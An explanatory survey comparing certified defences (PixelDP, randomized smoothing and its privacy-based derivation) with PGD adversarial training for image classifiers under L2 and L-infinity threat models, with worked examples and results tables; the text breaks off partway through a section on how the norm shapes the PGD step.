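# Certified Defences and Adversarial Training under L2 and L-infinity Attacks

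## What is being compared, and under which attacks?

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. Researchers have known since 2013 that very small, deliberately chosen changes to a picture can make such a network return the wrong label. Of the many proposed defences, two families have lasted. Certified defences come with a mathematical proof that no change below a given size can alter a particular prediction. One branch takes its proof from differential privacy, a theory first developed to protect people whose records are in a database. Adversarial training uses attacked pictures to train the network. It offers no proof, but the resulting networks hold up fairly well against the attacks researchers have tried. How the two families compare depends on how the size of a change is measured, and most research uses either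 the L2 norm or the L-infinity norm.

### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A computer stores a colour picture as a list of numbers. Much of this research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each photograph measures 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the list has d = 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 entries, which researchers usually scale to between 0 and 1. A classifier is a function f that takes the list x and returns a label. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual method, in which the network computes a score between 0 and 1 for every label, the scores add up to 1, and the label with the highest score becomes the prediction. If an attacker adds a small change v to a list x that f labels correctly, and f(x + v) is a wrong label, then x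 + v is an adversarial example.

The name "adversarial examples" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They picked a wrong label and searched for the smallest change to an image, measured in L2, that would make the network give that label, keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. Finding the true minimum is hard, so they used an approximate search, which succeeded on every image they tried in every network they studied. The altered images were hard to tell from the originals by eye. A fair share of them also fooled other networks, including some trained on entirely different images.

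These changes have little in common with ordinary noise. In the same team's experiments on handwritten digits, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but about half of them still got the right label. When adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 were added instead, none of the digits got the right label.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a simple reason why small changes to an input can fool a model. Suppose a model multiplies each of d input values by a weight and adds up the results, and an attacker can shift each value by at most r. The attacker shifts a value up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, so every shift pushes the sum the same way. The sum then moves by r times d times the average size of a weight. This effect grows with the number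 of values, and a picture has thousands. Random shifts would mostly cancel out. Goodfellow et al. argued that real networks, though not linear, are close enough for the same thing to happen, and a quick attack based on this idea fooled a wide variety of models.

Models are still vulnerable to adversarial examples after a decade of work on the problem. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) attacked six commercial vision-language models using only methods that were about ten years old. The attacks had success rates of 22% to 100% on two kinds of task.

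### Two ways to measure a small change

A defence is hard to assess unless its designers state which attacks it is meant to withstand. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask designers to specify a threat model, which sets out the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted actions. Most work on image classifiers counts any wrong label as a success for the attacker, and assumes the attacker knows everything about the network and the defence except the random numbers that the defence draws afresh for each prediction. In practice, then, specifying the threat model means choosing a norm and a radius r, and the attacker may make any change v to the image whose size in that norm is at most r.

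The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of v, which is the square root of the sum of the d squared changes. A limit on it applies to the picture as a whole, so the attacker can make larger changes to a few values or small changes to all of them. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. A limit on it caps the change to each value separately, but not how many values change. Goodfellow and his co-authors gave a practical reason to use the L-infinity norm. Digital pictures commonly store each value in 8 bits, which discards anything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not react to smaller differences.

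One inequality ties the two norms together:

‖v‖∞ ≤ ‖v‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖v‖∞

The left half of the inequality holds because the sum of squares includes the square of the largest change. The right half holds because the sum has d terms, none larger than that square. The L2 length equals the L-infinity size when an attacker changes a single value, and is √d times as large when the attacker changes every value by the same amount. For CIFAR-10, √d is about 55.4, so the L2 length can be anywhere from 1 to about 55.4 times the L-infinity size.

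The usual radii are well within that margin. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a widely used public ranking of robust classifiers, tests CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2. Both radii come from earlier work and were chosen so that a change within the limit should not alter a picture's true label. Neither threat model contains the other, as three sample changes show.

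| Change to a CIFAR-10 picture | L-infinity size | L2 length | Within 8/255 in L-infinity? | Within 0.5 in L2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 in all 3,072 values | 0.031 | 1.74 | yes | no |
| 0.5 in one value | 0.5 | 0.5 | no | yes |
| 2/255 in all 3,072 values | 0.008 | 0.43 | yes | yes |

A typical L-infinity attack shifts every value by 8/255, which gives it an L2 length about three and a half times the L2 budget of 0.5. Shifting a single value by 0.5 uses the whole L2 budget and is about 16 times the L-infinity budget. An attacker limited to the L2 budget could shift at most 254 of the 3,072 values by the full 8/255.

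Neither threat model contains the other whenever the L2 radius lies between the L-infinity radius and √d times that radius. For CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity radius of 8/255, this range is 0.031 to 1.74. Croce and Hein (2022) note in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models* that researchers choose radii this way in practice, since otherwise robustness to the larger set would imply robustness to the smaller. The customary ImageNet radii, 4/255 for L-infinity and 3.0 for L2, also meet this condition, because the upper limit for the L2 radius is about 6.1 at the common image size of 224 by 224 pixels.

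A defence can therefore be as robust as claimed in one norm and fail in the other. Carlini and Athalye's group draw a rule from this for people who attack defences. If a team claims to resist L2 changes up to 1.5, an L-infinity attack of size 0.1 whose L2 size exceeds 1.5 does not refute the claim, although it may show that the defence is of limited use.

Both norms are also poor models of what a real attacker might do. Rotating a picture slightly leaves it recognisable but changes many pixel values by large amounts, so neither norm treats the change as small. The same group concede this but still defend the norms, arguing that a model that fails against simple norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail against realistic ones too.

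### Why anyone wanted a proof

Most early defences were heuristics. Researchers tried an idea that ought to make attacks harder, ran the known attacks, and reported that those attacks failed. Lecuyer and colleagues recount that one team proposed distillation, which trains a network on the softened outputs of another, and that other researchers soon broke it. They also describe a team that argued that the small movements of a real camera would spoil any attack, after which someone built an attack that survived rotation and scaling.

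The most damaging audit came from Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They examined nine defences without proofs from a single year of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, all of which had been presented by their designers as safe against an attacker with full knowledge. Seven relied on what they call obfuscated gradients. A standard attack computes which direction of change in each pixel value would most increase the network's error, then takes a small step in that direction. If the defence includes an operation that prevents this computation, such as a crude filter on the input, the attack fails even though adversarial examples still exist. Athalye and colleagues replaced that operation with a smooth approximation when computing directions, and used related techniques for defences that relied on randomness. They broke six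 of the seven completely and one in part. On CIFAR-10, at an L-infinity radius of 0.031, four of these defences kept between 0% and 9% accuracy, while an adversarially trained network kept 47%.

Defences continued to fail even after testing improved. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past thirteen more published defences, although the designers had tried to tailor attacks to their own methods. By 2025, later analysis had shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective, according to *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The difficulty is that, as Athalye and colleagues point out, an attacker needs one method that works, whereas a defender has to show that no method does. A defender can show this with a proof, but not with a list of failed attacks.

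Certified defences prove robustness in several ways, which *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) sorts by mechanism. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of a picture, returns the most frequent label, and uses the vote to compute a radius within which the label cannot change, up to a small chance of statistical error. PixelDP (Lecuyer and colleagues, 2018) used differential privacy to obtain this kind of guarantee. Interval bound propagation computes, layer by layer, the lowest and highest value each unit in the network could take under any permitted change. Its guarantee is certain, but designers have to train the network for it. Lipschitz methods limit how fast the outputs can change as the input changes.

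All of these prove only that the label stays the same, not that it is correct. A classifier that gave every picture the same label would be certified everywhere. Cullen and colleagues stress that a picture somebody has already attacked can also be certified.

Adversarial training has the same goal as certified training but approximates it differently. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) explains the difference in terms of the loss, which measures how wrong a network is on a picture and which training reduces. Ideally, training would minimise the worst loss that any permitted change to the picture could cause, but nobody can compute that for a network of useful size. Adversarial training instead uses the loss on an attacked picture, usually one found with PGD, the standard step-by-step attack. Because this loss may be lower than the worst case,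 a network that does well on it may still be vulnerable to stronger attacks, as *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) points out. Certified training that relies on bounds through the layers uses an upper bound on the worst loss, so a network that does well on that bound is safe on that picture.

### Three kinds of accuracy

Published results show the same gap between optimistic and pessimistic figures. Clean accuracy, the share of unattacked test pictures that the classifier gets right, is easy to measure. Researchers would like to know true robust accuracy, the share that it gets right under every permitted change. Croce and Andriushchenko's team point out that computing this exactly is intractable in general, and for norm-bounded changes it is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Researchers therefore bound it from above and below.

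Suppose they attack every test picture. Each success removes a picture from the robust count for good. Each failure leaves open whether no adversarial example exists or the attack was too weak to find one. The share of pictures that survive, the empirical robust accuracy, is therefore an upper bound. Now suppose they try to prove each picture safe instead. Each proof puts a correctly classified picture into the robust count for good, while a missing proof may reflect only a weak method of proof. The share that they classify correctly and prove safe, the certified accuracy, is a lower bound. For one classifier, one norm and one radius:

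certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy ≤ clean accuracy

(With randomized smoothing, the first step carries the small chance of error already mentioned.)

Comparing one network's certified accuracy, a lower bound, with another's empirical robust accuracy, an upper bound, can be misleading, as an invented example shows. Network A classifies 80 of 100 pictures correctly. Of those 80, 45 are proven robust, 18 can be changed by attacks so that A misclassifies them, and 17 are undecided, so A's true robust accuracy is between 45% and 62%. Network B, which has undergone adversarial training, withstands attack on 60 pictures, but none of them can be proven robust. B looks far stronger when its 60% is set against A's 45%, yet the true robust accuracies could be 62% for A and 50% for B. This comparison would show which network is more robust only if A's certified accuracy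 exceeded B's empirical robust accuracy in the same norm at the same radius, in which case A would be more robust.

The gap between the bounds and the true values varies a good deal. For adversarially trained networks, the attack figures look fairly stable. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) compared new combinations of attacks with AutoAttack, the standard set. On 13 held-out models, the new combinations lowered accuracy by an average of 1.5 points more than AutoAttack in L2, and did very slightly worse than AutoAttack in L-infinity. Some models were exceptions, such as an ImageNet model whose L2 accuracy fell from 20.3% to 15.5%. But agreement between attacks doesn't prove the figures are accurate, and because every attack in the pool follows gradients, they might all miss the same adversarial examples.

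The lower bound from certification can be much looser. The RobustBench team warn that certificates often badly underestimate robustness, especially when the network was trained without certification in mind. De Palma reports that programs that search for proofs cannot finish in reasonable time on adversarially trained networks. A certified accuracy near zero for such a network mostly reflects the limits of the proof method, so a fair comparison should evaluate both classifiers by attack or both by certification.

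### What it would take for one defence to dominate

One defence dominates another if it is at least as robust at every radius in both L2 and L-infinity, at least as good in clean accuracy, compute and strength of guarantee, and better in at least one of these respects. Compute covers both training and classifying pictures. Randomized smoothing makes classification slower because it runs the network on many noisy copies of each picture. A proof that holds with certainty ranks above one with a small chance of error, and either ranks above a record of failed attacks.

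One defence does not dominate another if it falls behind on even a single count. Scionis and colleagues tested two networks of the same modest design from the same earlier project, one trained on L2 attacks and the other on L-infinity attacks. Under AutoAttack at the usual CIFAR-10 radii, the L2-trained network kept 77.1% accuracy in L2 and 44.1% in L-infinity, while the L-infinity-trained network kept 65.7% and 57.6%. Neither dominates the other, but someone who had seen results in only one norm would have picked a clear winner.

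Varying the L2 radius on CIFAR-10 moved 17 of the 20 defences by at least five places in the ranking.

Obtaining a robustness guarantee reduces a network's performance in other respects. In early 2026, De Palma, working with L-infinity perturbations, still found that adversarially trained networks had markedly better clean accuracy and empirical robustness than certifiably robust ones.

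## How does a privacy guarantee become a robustness certificate?

Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can affect the published result of a computation. In 2018 Lecuyer and colleagues noticed that a robust classifier needs a similar limit on how much a small change to a picture can affect the output. Their defence, PixelDP, adds random noise while a network classifies a picture, and derives its certified radius from the resulting privacy guarantee. Their formula for that radius was far from the best possible. Other researchers soon found a better one without using privacy, and in 2024 a group that included Lecuyer derived the same formula from a more exact form of differential privacy.

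### What differential privacy guarantees

Suppose a hospital publishes the average cholesterol level of its patients. Somebody who knows the level of every patient but one can work out the last level from the average. The hospital can prevent this by adding random noise to the published figure, as long as the noise is large compared with how much any one patient can shift the average.

Differential privacy makes this precise. Let M be a randomised algorithm, let D and D′ be any two databases that differ in one record, and let S be any set of possible outputs. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

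P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

The databases are fixed, and the probabilities come only from the noise inside M. The smaller ε (epsilon) and δ (delta) are, the less the output depends on any one record. If ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, changing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^0.1, an increase of about 10.5%. A δ above zero permits a small further increase.

Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, interpret the definition as a limit on an attacker who sees the output and tries to tell whether the database was D or D′. If the attacker wrongly guesses D′ 5% of the time when the database is D, they can correctly guess D′ at most e^ε × 5% + δ of the time when it is D′. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, that is about 5.5%, barely better than the 5% they would get by guessing D′ at random 5% of the time.

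The guarantee also holds after any later computation on the output, a property called post-processing. Let h be a function whose only input is the output of M. Then h(M(D)) is in a set S exactly when M(D) is in the set of outputs that h maps into S. The definition already covers that set, so the inequality holds with the same ε and δ. PixelDP relies on this property because h can be an entire neural network.

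### Treating pixels as records

In PixelDP the database is one picture x, and its records are the pixel values. Lecuyer and colleagues call x and x + v neighbours if the size of v in a chosen norm is at most L, whereas privacy researchers usually call two databases neighbours if they differ in one record, however large the difference. A randomised classifier A gives each label k a score A_k(x) between 0 and 1, and it must be (ε, δ)-differentially private for neighbours in the PixelDP sense. The prediction is the label with the highest E[A_k(x)], which is the score averaged over the noise.

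Privacy limits probabilities, whereas the prediction depends on averages. A lemma connects them. If a private output A(x) always lies between 0 and b, then for every permitted change v

E[A(x)] ≤ e^ε · E[A(x + v)] + bδ

To prove the lemma, we write the average of A(x), which lies between 0 and b, as the integral of P(A(x) > t) over t from 0 to b. For each t, the outputs above t form a set, so the privacy inequality gives P(A(x) > t) ≤ e^ε · P(A(x + v) > t) + δ. Integrating both sides over t gives the lemma, because δ integrates to bδ. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so here b = 1.

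Now suppose that k is the top label for x and an attacker adds v. The lemma bounds the new average score of k from below:

E[A_k(x + v)] ≥ (E[A_k(x)] − δ) / e^ε

The lemma still holds with x and x + v swapped, and in that form it bounds the score of every other label i from above:

E[A_i(x + v)] ≤ e^ε · E[A_i(x)] + δ

The label cannot change if the lower bound for k exceeds the upper bound for every other label. Multiplying by e^ε and collecting terms gives the certificate:

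E[A_k(x)] > e^(2ε) · max E[A_i(x)] + (1 + e^ε)δ

where the maximum runs over all labels other than k. The factor e^ε enters twice because the attacker may lower the top score and raise the runner-up's score with the same change.

Lecuyer and colleagues built their networks with ε = 1 and δ = 0.05. With those values, the top label's average score must exceed 7.39 times the runner-up's average plus 0.186. If only two labels have nonzero scores, the top label's average must be more than 0.903.

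The robustness certificate would hold with certainty if a computer could calculate the average scores exactly, even though people in privacy work often think of δ as a small chance that the protection fails. No score can exceed 1, so an event of probability δ can shift an average by at most δ, and the term (1 + e^ε)δ already allows for that shift.

### Putting the noise into a network

A PixelDP network begins with a function g that processes the picture. A noise layer then adds random numbers to the output of g, and the rest of the network, h, turns the noisy result into scores:

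A(x) = h(g(x) + noise)

Only the noisy version of g(x) has to be private, because post-processing by h preserves the guarantee. The designer can therefore leave h unchanged, provided h receives information about x only through the noise layer.

How much noise the network needs depends on the sensitivity of g, which is the largest change in its output per unit change in its input:

Δ(p,q) = max ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖_q / ‖x − x′‖_p

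Here p is the norm that bounds the attack, and q is the norm that suits the noise. An attacker with a budget of L can shift the output of g by at most Δ · L, so the noise has to hide a shift of that size. PixelDP uses one of two kinds of noise.

Laplace noise with standard deviation √2 · Δ(p,1) · L/ε gives (ε, 0)-differential privacy. Its density falls off exponentially on both sides of the centre, with scale c, so moving the centre by s changes the density at any point by a factor of at most e^(|s|/c). With many noisy values the exponents add up, so the shift is measured by the sum of the absolute changes, or L1 norm.

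Gaussian noise with standard deviation

σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) · Δ(p,2) · L/ε

gives (ε, δ)-differential privacy for ε up to 1. Far from the centre, the ratio between two shifted Gaussian densities has no upper limit, and δ pays for those rare outcomes. In return, the shift is measured in L2. For L = 0.1, a sensitivity of 1, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives a σ of about 0.25. If the noise stays the same and the attack doubles in size, ε doubles, so the guarantee weakens gradually.

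The simplest option is to add the noise to the pixels. Then g leaves the image unchanged, and its L2 sensitivity is 1. The noise can also be added after the first layer, which in most image networks multiplies the image by a matrix of weights. The L2 sensitivity of such a layer is the matrix's largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which it can stretch an input. For L-infinity attacks, Lecuyer and colleagues had only loose bounds on the sensitivity. If the noise is added deeper in the network, a designer can multiply the sensitivities of the layers before it, but the product overestimates the true sensitivity more with every layer, and the calculation doesn't work for common components such as batch normalisation. They therefore recommend adding the noise early.

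They also found a way to protect a network that someone else has already trained. They trained a small auto-encoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input, with a noise layer after its first convolution. They placed it in front of Inception-v3, a large image classifier from Google, and trained the combination for another 20,000 steps while keeping the auto-encoder fixed. Inception receives only the auto-encoder's private output, and post-processing preserves privacy, so Inception's scores are private too. The method avoided training Inception from scratch and produced the first certificates for ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

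In principle, the certificate needs noise only when the network makes a prediction. But a network trained without noise classifies noisy images badly, and Lecuyer and colleagues found that its certified accuracy is close to zero. Training with noise causes a different problem if any layers (g) come before the noise layer. Training can reduce the loss by enlarging the weights in g until the noise is negligible compared with the signal. The sensitivity grows with the weights, and the guarantee no longer holds. To keep the sensitivity fixed, the team rescales the weights of g or corrects them after each training step. The layers after the noise don't need this correction.

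### Estimating the averages

Nobody can calculate exactly how a large network's scores average out under noise. PixelDP estimates the averages by running the network n times on the same picture with fresh noise each time. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, then supplies a margin. With K labels and a confidence level η, all the true averages lie within

√( ln(2K/(1 − η)) / (2n) )

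of the estimates with probability at least η. To be safe, the certificate uses the lower end of the range for the top label and the upper end for all the others.

Lecuyer and colleagues report that certifying a prediction typically took about 300 runs. For ten labels and 95% confidence, 300 runs leave a margin of error of 0.10, so an estimate of 0.9 for the top label counts as 0.8, and an estimate of 0.1 for another label counts as 0.2. Halving the margin takes four times as many runs. They also tried replacing the scores with votes, where each run gives 1 to its top label and 0 to the rest. Certified accuracy rose with votes, which allow a narrower margin and push the averages further apart.

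A PixelDP certificate can be wrong only because of estimation error, with probability at most 1 − η. An attacker could try to exploit this by submitting the same picture repeatedly until an unlucky draw produces a false certificate, or by controlling the random numbers.

So far L has been a fixed attack size that a picture either withstands or does not. To get a radius for each picture, PixelDP keeps the noise level constant and finds the largest L for which the certificate still holds.

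### A tighter radius for the same noise

Suppose the noise goes directly on the pixels and each noisy copy casts one vote. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave this procedure the name that most researchers now use. They credited the idea to PixelDP, and explained that they had changed the name because their analysis did not involve differential privacy. Let pA be the probability that the base classifier gives a noisy copy the top label A, and let pB be the probability of the runner-up B. Cohen and his co-authors proved that the smoothed classifier returns A for every change whose L2 length is below

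r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal random number falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. For example, Φ(1.28) is about 0.9, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28.

Their proof finds the worst base classifier that could have produced the observed votes. In the simplest case, there are only two labels. The noisy copies of x form a Gaussian cloud centred on x, and the attacker moves the centre to x + v. Of all the base classifiers that give label A to a share pA of the first cloud, the worst gives A to the smallest possible share of the second. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the best statistical test with a given error rate, shows that this classifier assigns A to the points that are most likely under the first cloud relative to the second. Because the two Gaussian clouds have equal width, those points all lie on one side of a flat boundary at right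 angles to v.

The problem is now one-dimensional. The boundary lies at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(pA) from x in the direction of v. Moving the centre by ‖v‖₂ towards it leaves label A with a share of

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖v‖₂/σ)

This is above one half exactly when ‖v‖₂ is below σΦ⁻¹(pA). With two labels, pB is 1 − pA. Since Φ⁻¹(1 − pA) equals −Φ⁻¹(pA), the result matches the general formula.

The same construction shows that the radius is tight. For any v longer than r, the flat-boundary classifier fits the observed votes and still changes its label, so the vote shares alone are not enough to certify a larger radius. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) also calls this the tightest certificate available from the prediction probability alone, so any improvement has to use more information about the base classifier.

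In practice pA also has to be estimated. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the top label and 100,000 new ones to find a lower limit on pA. They set pB to 1 minus that limit. Each certificate had at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The number of samples also caps the radius. If all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the lower limit on pA is still only about 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ.

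After PixelDP and before this result, *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2018) gave an intermediate bound using Rényi divergence, a family of measures of how far apart two probability distributions are. The paper calculates, from the vote shares, the smallest divergence that would allow another label to overtake the top one. Adding v to a picture under Gaussian noise creates a divergence proportional to ‖v‖₂²/σ², and running the classifier cannot increase it. The label is safe if this divergence is below the calculated threshold. The bound uses whichever member of the family gives the largest radius.

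### One picture, three radii

Take σ = 0.25 and exact vote shares of 0.9 and 0.1. The tight formula gives

r = 0.125 × (1.2816 + 1.2816) = 0.320

The PixelDP calculation has two free parameters, ε and δ. For any ε, the certificate tolerates a δ of up to (0.9 − 0.1 · e^(2ε)) / (1 + e^ε). Solving the formula for Gaussian noise for the attack size then gives

r = σε / √(2 ln(1.25/δ))

A larger ε increases the numerator but lowers the largest permitted δ. The radius is largest when ε is about 0.94. The largest permitted δ is then (0.9 − 0.655) / 3.56, or about 0.069, and the radius is 0.235 / 2.41, or about 0.098. Fixing δ at 0.05, as Lecuyer and colleagues did, reduces the radius only slightly, to 0.097.

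| Certificate for σ = 0.25 and votes of 0.9 and 0.1 | L2 radius |
|---|---|
| Lecuyer and colleagues, best ε and δ | 0.098 |
| Li and colleagues | 0.258 |
| Cohen and colleagues | 0.320 |

All three rows describe the same classifier with the same noise and differ only in the proof. The best proof gives a certified radius more than three times that of the first. Sampling reduces the radius much less than using a weaker proof does. If 90,000 of 100,000 noisy copies are classified as A, the lower limit on pA is about 0.897, and the tight radius drops from 0.320 to 0.316.

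The noise is much larger than the changes it protects against. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.25 has a typical L2 length of σ√d, or about 13.9, which is more than 40 times the certified radius. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the large random change drowns out the small malicious one. The noise also makes images look very different from the clean ones, so the base classifier must be trained on noisy images for its votes to be useful.

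### Recovering the tight radius from privacy

*Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024) showed that privacy, which had seemed an unnecessary step after Cohen's result, gives exactly the same radius once the accounting is exact. The pair ε and δ only roughly describes how well Gaussian noise hides a change, so Lyu and colleagues replace it with a curve, using Dong, Roth and Su's f-differential privacy.

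The curve again describes an attacker who sees a noisy output and guesses which of two inputs produced it. Any test the attacker uses has a false-alarm rate and a miss rate, and reducing one tends to increase the other. Let T(α) be the lowest miss rate that any test can achieve with a false-alarm rate of at most α. If the noise hid the change perfectly, T(α) would be 1 − α, which is what blind guessing achieves. For Gaussian noise and a change of L2 length r, Dong and colleagues give the exact curve:

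T(α) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − r/σ)

An (ε, δ) guarantee corresponds to a pair of straight lines that touch this curve from below, so a single guarantee leaves out most of the curve.

Post-processing also holds for the curve, so the curve limits even tests that use only the label of a noisy image. Two such tests are enough to derive the certified radius.

- Report an attack whenever the label is B. On the original picture this raises a false alarm with probability pB. On the attacked picture it can therefore succeed with probability at most 1 − T(pB), which is an upper limit on the new vote share of B.
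- Report an attack whenever the label is anything other than A. The false-alarm rate is 1 − pA. On the attacked picture the test misses with probability at least T(1 − pA). It misses exactly when the label is A, so this is a lower limit on the new vote share of A.

Label A stays ahead as long as T(1 − pA) is at least 1 − T(pB). Putting in the Gaussian curve turns this condition into

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ)

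Since Φ is strictly increasing, the quantities in brackets must satisfy the same inequality. The largest r for which this holds is (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)), the radius of Cohen and colleagues. The privacy derivation uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma to find the attacker's best test, while Cohen and colleagues use it to find the worst base classifier.

The exact curve also makes it possible to see where PixelDP lost two thirds of the radius. Dong and colleagues give the smallest valid δ for every ε. Writing μ for r/σ, it is

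δ(ε) = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2)

Using this in place of the formula with 1.25, while keeping the rest of the PixelDP certificate unchanged, raises the radius in the worked example from 0.098 to 0.262. The best setting is ε = 0 and δ = 0.4, which would be unsuitable for protecting a database. Most of the loss therefore came from a convenient but loose formula for Gaussian noise.

The remaining loss comes from how PixelDP treats the top label. Its certificate limits how far the vote share of A can fall from 0.9. It is better to limit how far the combined share of all other labels can rise from 0.1, because e^ε then multiplies a much smaller number. With ε = 0.82 and δ = 0.273, the share of the other labels after the attack is at most 2.27 × 0.1 + 0.273 = 0.5, and the exact formula allows this pair at a radius of 0.320, which is the tight radius. A single (ε, δ) pair is therefore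 enough in this example, but the pair needed changes with the vote shares, and the curve contains all such pairs.

For ordinary smoothing, the privacy view gives a guarantee exactly as strong as Cohen's. Lyu and colleagues adopted it because privacy theory also gives a way to add up the effects of several noisy steps, which they used to defend against L-infinity attacks.

### Private training protects something else

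In machine learning, differential privacy usually means private training, which protects the examples a network learned from. Robustness certification uses the same mathematics but applies it to almost entirely different things.

| | Private training | PixelDP |
|---|---|---|
| Database | the training set | one picture to classify |
| Record | one training example | one pixel value |
| Private output | the trained weights | the scores for that picture |
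| What it limits | what the weights reveal about any one example | how far a small change to the picture can move the scores |

The standard method for private training is DP-SGD. At each training step, it computes a gradient for every example, which is the change in the weights that would most reduce the loss on that example. It shortens any gradient that exceeds a set length, so that no example has too much influence, and adds Gaussian noise to the sum before updating the weights. Somebody who inspects the finished network can then learn little about whether a given picture was in the training set. This guarantee does not limit how the network responds when somebody alters a picture it has to classify, and PixelDP, in turn, does not hide the training data.

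In *Augment then Smooth*, Wu, Ashari Ghomi and colleagues (2023) found that private training does little to help certification. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with and without DP-SGD, applied randomized smoothing with σ = 0.25 to each, and counted the test images they could certify at an L2 radius of 0.25. The private networks all had ε = 3 and δ = 10⁻⁵.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, no smoothing | Certified accuracy at L2 radius 0.25 |
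|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8% | 9.5% |
| DP-SGD | 89.7% | 3.3% |
| DP-SGD with noisy copies of each picture | 87.6% | 41.8% |
| DP-SGD with attacked copies of each picture | 87.9% | 44.3% |

Neither of the first two networks had trained on noisy pictures, and both were nearly useless once smoothing added noise. Training on altered copies made the large difference on CIFAR-10. Private training did not always lower certified accuracy. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the DP-SGD network reached 88.3% certified accuracy at the same settings, compared with 83.6% for the ordinary network.

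Those copies create a privacy problem, because each one carries information about the original picture. Wu and colleagues solve it by averaging the gradients of all the copies of a picture before DP-SGD limits the length of the result. The picture then has no more influence on the weights than before, however many copies there are, so ε and δ stay the same. Smoothing at prediction time doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee either, because it uses only the finished weights and is therefore covered by the post-processing property.

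Earlier attempts to obtain both guarantees were more complicated. SecureSGD used PixelDP for its certificates and spread the training noise unevenly across the gradient. StoBatch added an auto-encoder and adversarial training, and TransDenoiser placed a separate denoising network in front of the classifier. At an L2 radius of 0.7 on CIFAR-10, the best version of the simpler method had a certified accuracy more than 250% higher than that of TransDenoiser, the strongest of the three. Wu and colleagues took the earlier methods' figures from a previous publication instead of rerunning the methods, and they used a different, smaller underlying network.

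## How does adversarial training work, and what does it leave unproved?

Adversarial training teaches a network using attacked pictures, and adds no noise when the network later classifies a picture. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks this way in 2014, with a quick one-step attack. Most researchers now start from the version in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), which used an attack with several steps and stated exactly what the training should achieve.

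### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss over the training pictures as small as possible. Mądry and his co-authors replaced the loss on each picture with the highest loss an attacker could cause:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖v‖ ≤ r of ℓ(θ, x + v, y) ]

Here y is the true label of picture x, ℓ is the loss, and E is the average over pictures. In the inner maximum, the attacker finds the worst permitted change v while the weights stay fixed. The designer then solves the outer minimum by adjusting the weights to keep the average loss low even under these changes. If the worst loss on a picture is close to zero, no permitted change can make the model misclassify it.

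Training alternates between the two problems. For each batch of pictures, the program searches for changes that raise the loss, then updates the weights as if the attacked pictures were the training data. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, justifies this update if the loss is smooth and the search finds the exact maximum. Neither condition holds for real networks, because their loss has kinks and the search is only approximate. Mądry's team used the update anyway, and the loss on attacked pictures fell steadily.

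The search itself is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It works as follows:

1. Start from a random change v within the radius r.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss, which gives the effect of a small change in each input value.
3. Take a short step in the direction that raises the loss fastest.
4. If v is now larger than r, project it, which means replacing it with the nearest permitted change. Keep all pixel values between 0 and 1.
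5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained a network against PGD attacks with an L-infinity radius of 8/255 and seven steps of size 2/255. The network had 87.3% clean accuracy, compared with 95.2% for the same design with ordinary training. Its accuracy was 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

Network size also matters. A robust network has to keep the whole region around each picture on the correct side of its decision boundary, which requires a more complicated boundary than separating the pictures alone. When Mądry's team trained small networks against PGD, some ended up giving every picture the same label.

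### How the norm enters

The choice of norm affects steps 3 and 4. A small change v raises the loss by about the sum of each gradient entry times the matching entry of v. The best step makes this sum as large as possible within the allowed step size.

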